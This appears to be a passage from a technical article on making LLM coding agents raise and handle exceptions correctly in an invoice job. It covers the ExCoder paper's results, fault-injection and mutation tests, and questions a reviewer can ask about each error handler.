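In *Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior*, the developer first writes a test that requires an exception, and the model then has to make the code raise it. The paper argues that most earlier tools tried to keep exceptions from going unhandled, which doesn't help a developer who wants the program to raise one.

On the invoice job, such a test might deal with a rate service that responds but sends nonsense:

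```python
def test_invalid_rate_is_rejected():
    with patch("billing.get_rate", return_value=-1):
        with pytest.raises(InvalidRateError):
            total_in_dollars([Invoice("JPY", 15000)])
```

Python multiplies an invoice by -1 without raising an exception, so the test passes only if somebody adds a check that raises one.

The paper's tool, ExCoder, runs the tests first and records which lines they reach and which exceptions already occur. It gives the model this record and the names of the variables, functions and exceptions the code can use. The names were more useful than the record because the model could put them straight into its code.

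To test ExCoder, the researchers took 304 Java methods from 75 projects and removed the code that raised exceptions. They kept the developers' tests and asked five models to restore the missing code. GPT-5 Mini passed all the developers' tests at the first attempt in 82.7 per cent of cases when it was given only the method and the tests that required exceptions. With ExCoder, it did so in 95.0 per cent. For Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, the rates were 73.4 and 85.9 per cent. When Qwen was also given its errors and allowed to try again up to four times, its rate with ExCoder rose to 96.0 per cent.

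Code that passed the tests wasn't always right. Two experienced programmers and Claude Opus 5 compared Qwen's passing code with the developers' originals. Of the 263 methods that passed with ExCoder, 65 behaved differently from the original. In 41 of those, the new check was too lenient and missed some cases where the original would have raised an exception, while in eight it was too strict.

The invoice test has the same weakness. A model could pass it with `if rate < 0: raise InvalidRateError`. If the service then returns a rate of 0, the code accepts it, the yen invoices add nothing to the total, and the total is 2,000 dollars too low. The test's only example of a bad rate was -1, so the model had to guess whether 0 was also invalid. A second test could check that a rate of 0 raises the error too.

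ExCoder's ordinary prompt did about as badly on this point, with 25.6 per cent of its passing code differing from the original. Giving the model more information about the program helped it pass more tests but didn't make up for examples missing from the tests.

The study covers only code that raises an exception itself. The researchers left existing handlers in place unless the handlers raised exceptions, so the results don't show whether a model would remove a handler that swallows an exception. Still, this is the only one of these generation methods that starts by specifying when the program must fail. A team can use it without ExCoder by writing tests for those failures before an agent starts work.

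### Breaking the rate service on purpose

The earlier test replaces the whole `get_rate` function with one that raises `RateLookupError`, so it can't detect an error that `get_rate` itself hides. If an agent moves the default of 1.0 into `get_rate`, the test will still pass.

Fault injection means causing a failure deliberately to see how a program responds. The further the failure is from the code under test, the more handlers the test can check. Suppose the job reads the address of the rate service from a setting. This test gives it an address where nothing is listening and runs the whole job as the nightly scheduler would:

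```python
def test_job_stops_when_rate_service_is_down():
    settings = {**os.environ, "RATE_SERVICE_URL": "http://localhost:1"}
    job = subprocess.run([sys.executable, "run_invoices.py"],
                         env=settings, capture_output=True, text=True)
    assert job.returncode != 0
    assert "RateLookupError" in job.stderr
    assert "Total" not in job.stdout
```

The first check requires a non-zero exit code, so the scheduler can tell that the job failed. The second requires the right error in the output, because a missing invoice file would also stop the job. The third makes sure the job didn't print a total anyway. The test will fail whether the bad default is in `get_rate`, the invoice loop or some other function.

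The job needs a sample file with at least one yen invoice. It also needs a second test with the service working, because a job that always fails would pass the first test. That test covers only a service that is down. A service that responds slowly or sends yesterday's rates would need separate tests, and nobody can think of every failure.

OpenAI suggests asking Codex for unit tests that include "edge cases and failure paths". This is sensible, but it lets the agent choose the expected outcome, and the agent may write a test that expects a failed lookup to return a rate of 1.0. A better prompt would specify that if a lookup fails, the job must stop with a `RateLookupError` and print no total.

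Mutation testing can find handlers that no test constrains. Suppose a tool makes two changes to the handler that uses 1.0, one at a time, and reruns the tests after each:

| Change to the handler | Tests only with a working lookup | Also a test that a failed lookup gives a number | Also a test that it turns 15,000 yen into 15,000 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use 2.0 instead of 1.0 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
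| Raise the exception again | Pass | Fail | Fail |

In the first column of results, the tests pass whatever the handler does, so none of them checks it. In the second, a test checks that there is a number but not which number. Either result is a reason for the programmer to look at that handler and decide what it should do. The first result would be common for agents' Python code, because the tests that Dipongkor and colleagues ran missed 81 per cent of new `try` and `except` lines.

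The last set of tests detects both changes, so it gets a perfect mutation testing result even though it requires the wrong total. Somebody still has to decide whether the original behaviour was correct.

If the job correctly has no handler, the tool has nothing to change, but the programmer can add the bad handler on purpose and run the tests. If the tests still pass, an agent could later add the same handler unnoticed.

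### When stopping does more harm

All of these remedies can be overdone. Suppose the invoice job also puts the company's logo at the top of its report, and one night the logo file is missing. An agent under strict instructions to fail early may have written code that lets that exception stop the job, leaving 1,000 invoices unpaid.

Whether stopping is worth the cost depends on what would happen otherwise. If each missed night costs 500 dollars in late fees and the rate service fails on six nights a year, stopping costs 3,000 dollars a year. Using the invented rate for a single night makes the total 298,000 dollars too high, so stopping is clearly better when the rate is missing. Stopping for a missing logo would incur a late fee just to avoid a slightly plainer report.

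Needless stops can also lead to hidden errors later. If the job wakes an engineer three times over a missing logo, the engineer may wrap the whole job in a broad error handler, which will also hide the next failed rate lookup.

Letting an exception propagate doesn't have to stop the program. The function that loads the logo can raise an exception, and the function that prints the report can catch it, leave a blank space and note that the logo is missing. This puts the decision in the function where the logo's purpose is clear. Instructions to an agent should specify which parts of the output are optional, because "never use a fallback" and "never crash" are both wrong for this job.

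### Questions to ask about each handler

A reviewer can check a handler with four questions. Here they are for the invented rate and for a more defensible fallback, in which the job uses last night's rate and marks the total as provisional:

| Question | Rate of 1.0 | Last night's rate, with the total marked provisional |
|---|---|---|
| Which failure does the handler expect? | A failed lookup | A failed lookup |
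| Who learns of it? | Whoever reads the log | Whoever reads the total |
| Is the substitute valid? | No, a yen is not worth a dollar | For an estimate, if the finance department agrees, but perhaps not for payments |
| Which test triggers it? | Often none | One that breaks the lookup and checks both the rate and the mark |

Both handlers do equally well on the first question, which is roughly the limit of what a linter can check. The question about the substitute is the hardest, since the answer may not be in the code. A programmer reviewing the invoice job may have to ask someone in finance how old a rate can be before it is useless.

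The questions also work for a model that reviews code. In Vagabond Research's trials, models diagnosed every problem when the blogger asked about it directly but missed most in open-ended reviews. A reviewer can ask a direct question, such as "What does the caller receive if this lookup fails?", about every handler without knowing which ones are bad. The model's answer is only a prediction, so for anything involving money the reviewer should also run the test.

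When nobody can say which failure a Python exception handler is meant to catch, the reviewer can delete the handler and run the job on test data. If an exception appears, it will show what the handler was catching, and the programmer can either fix the cause or write a handler for that specific failure.
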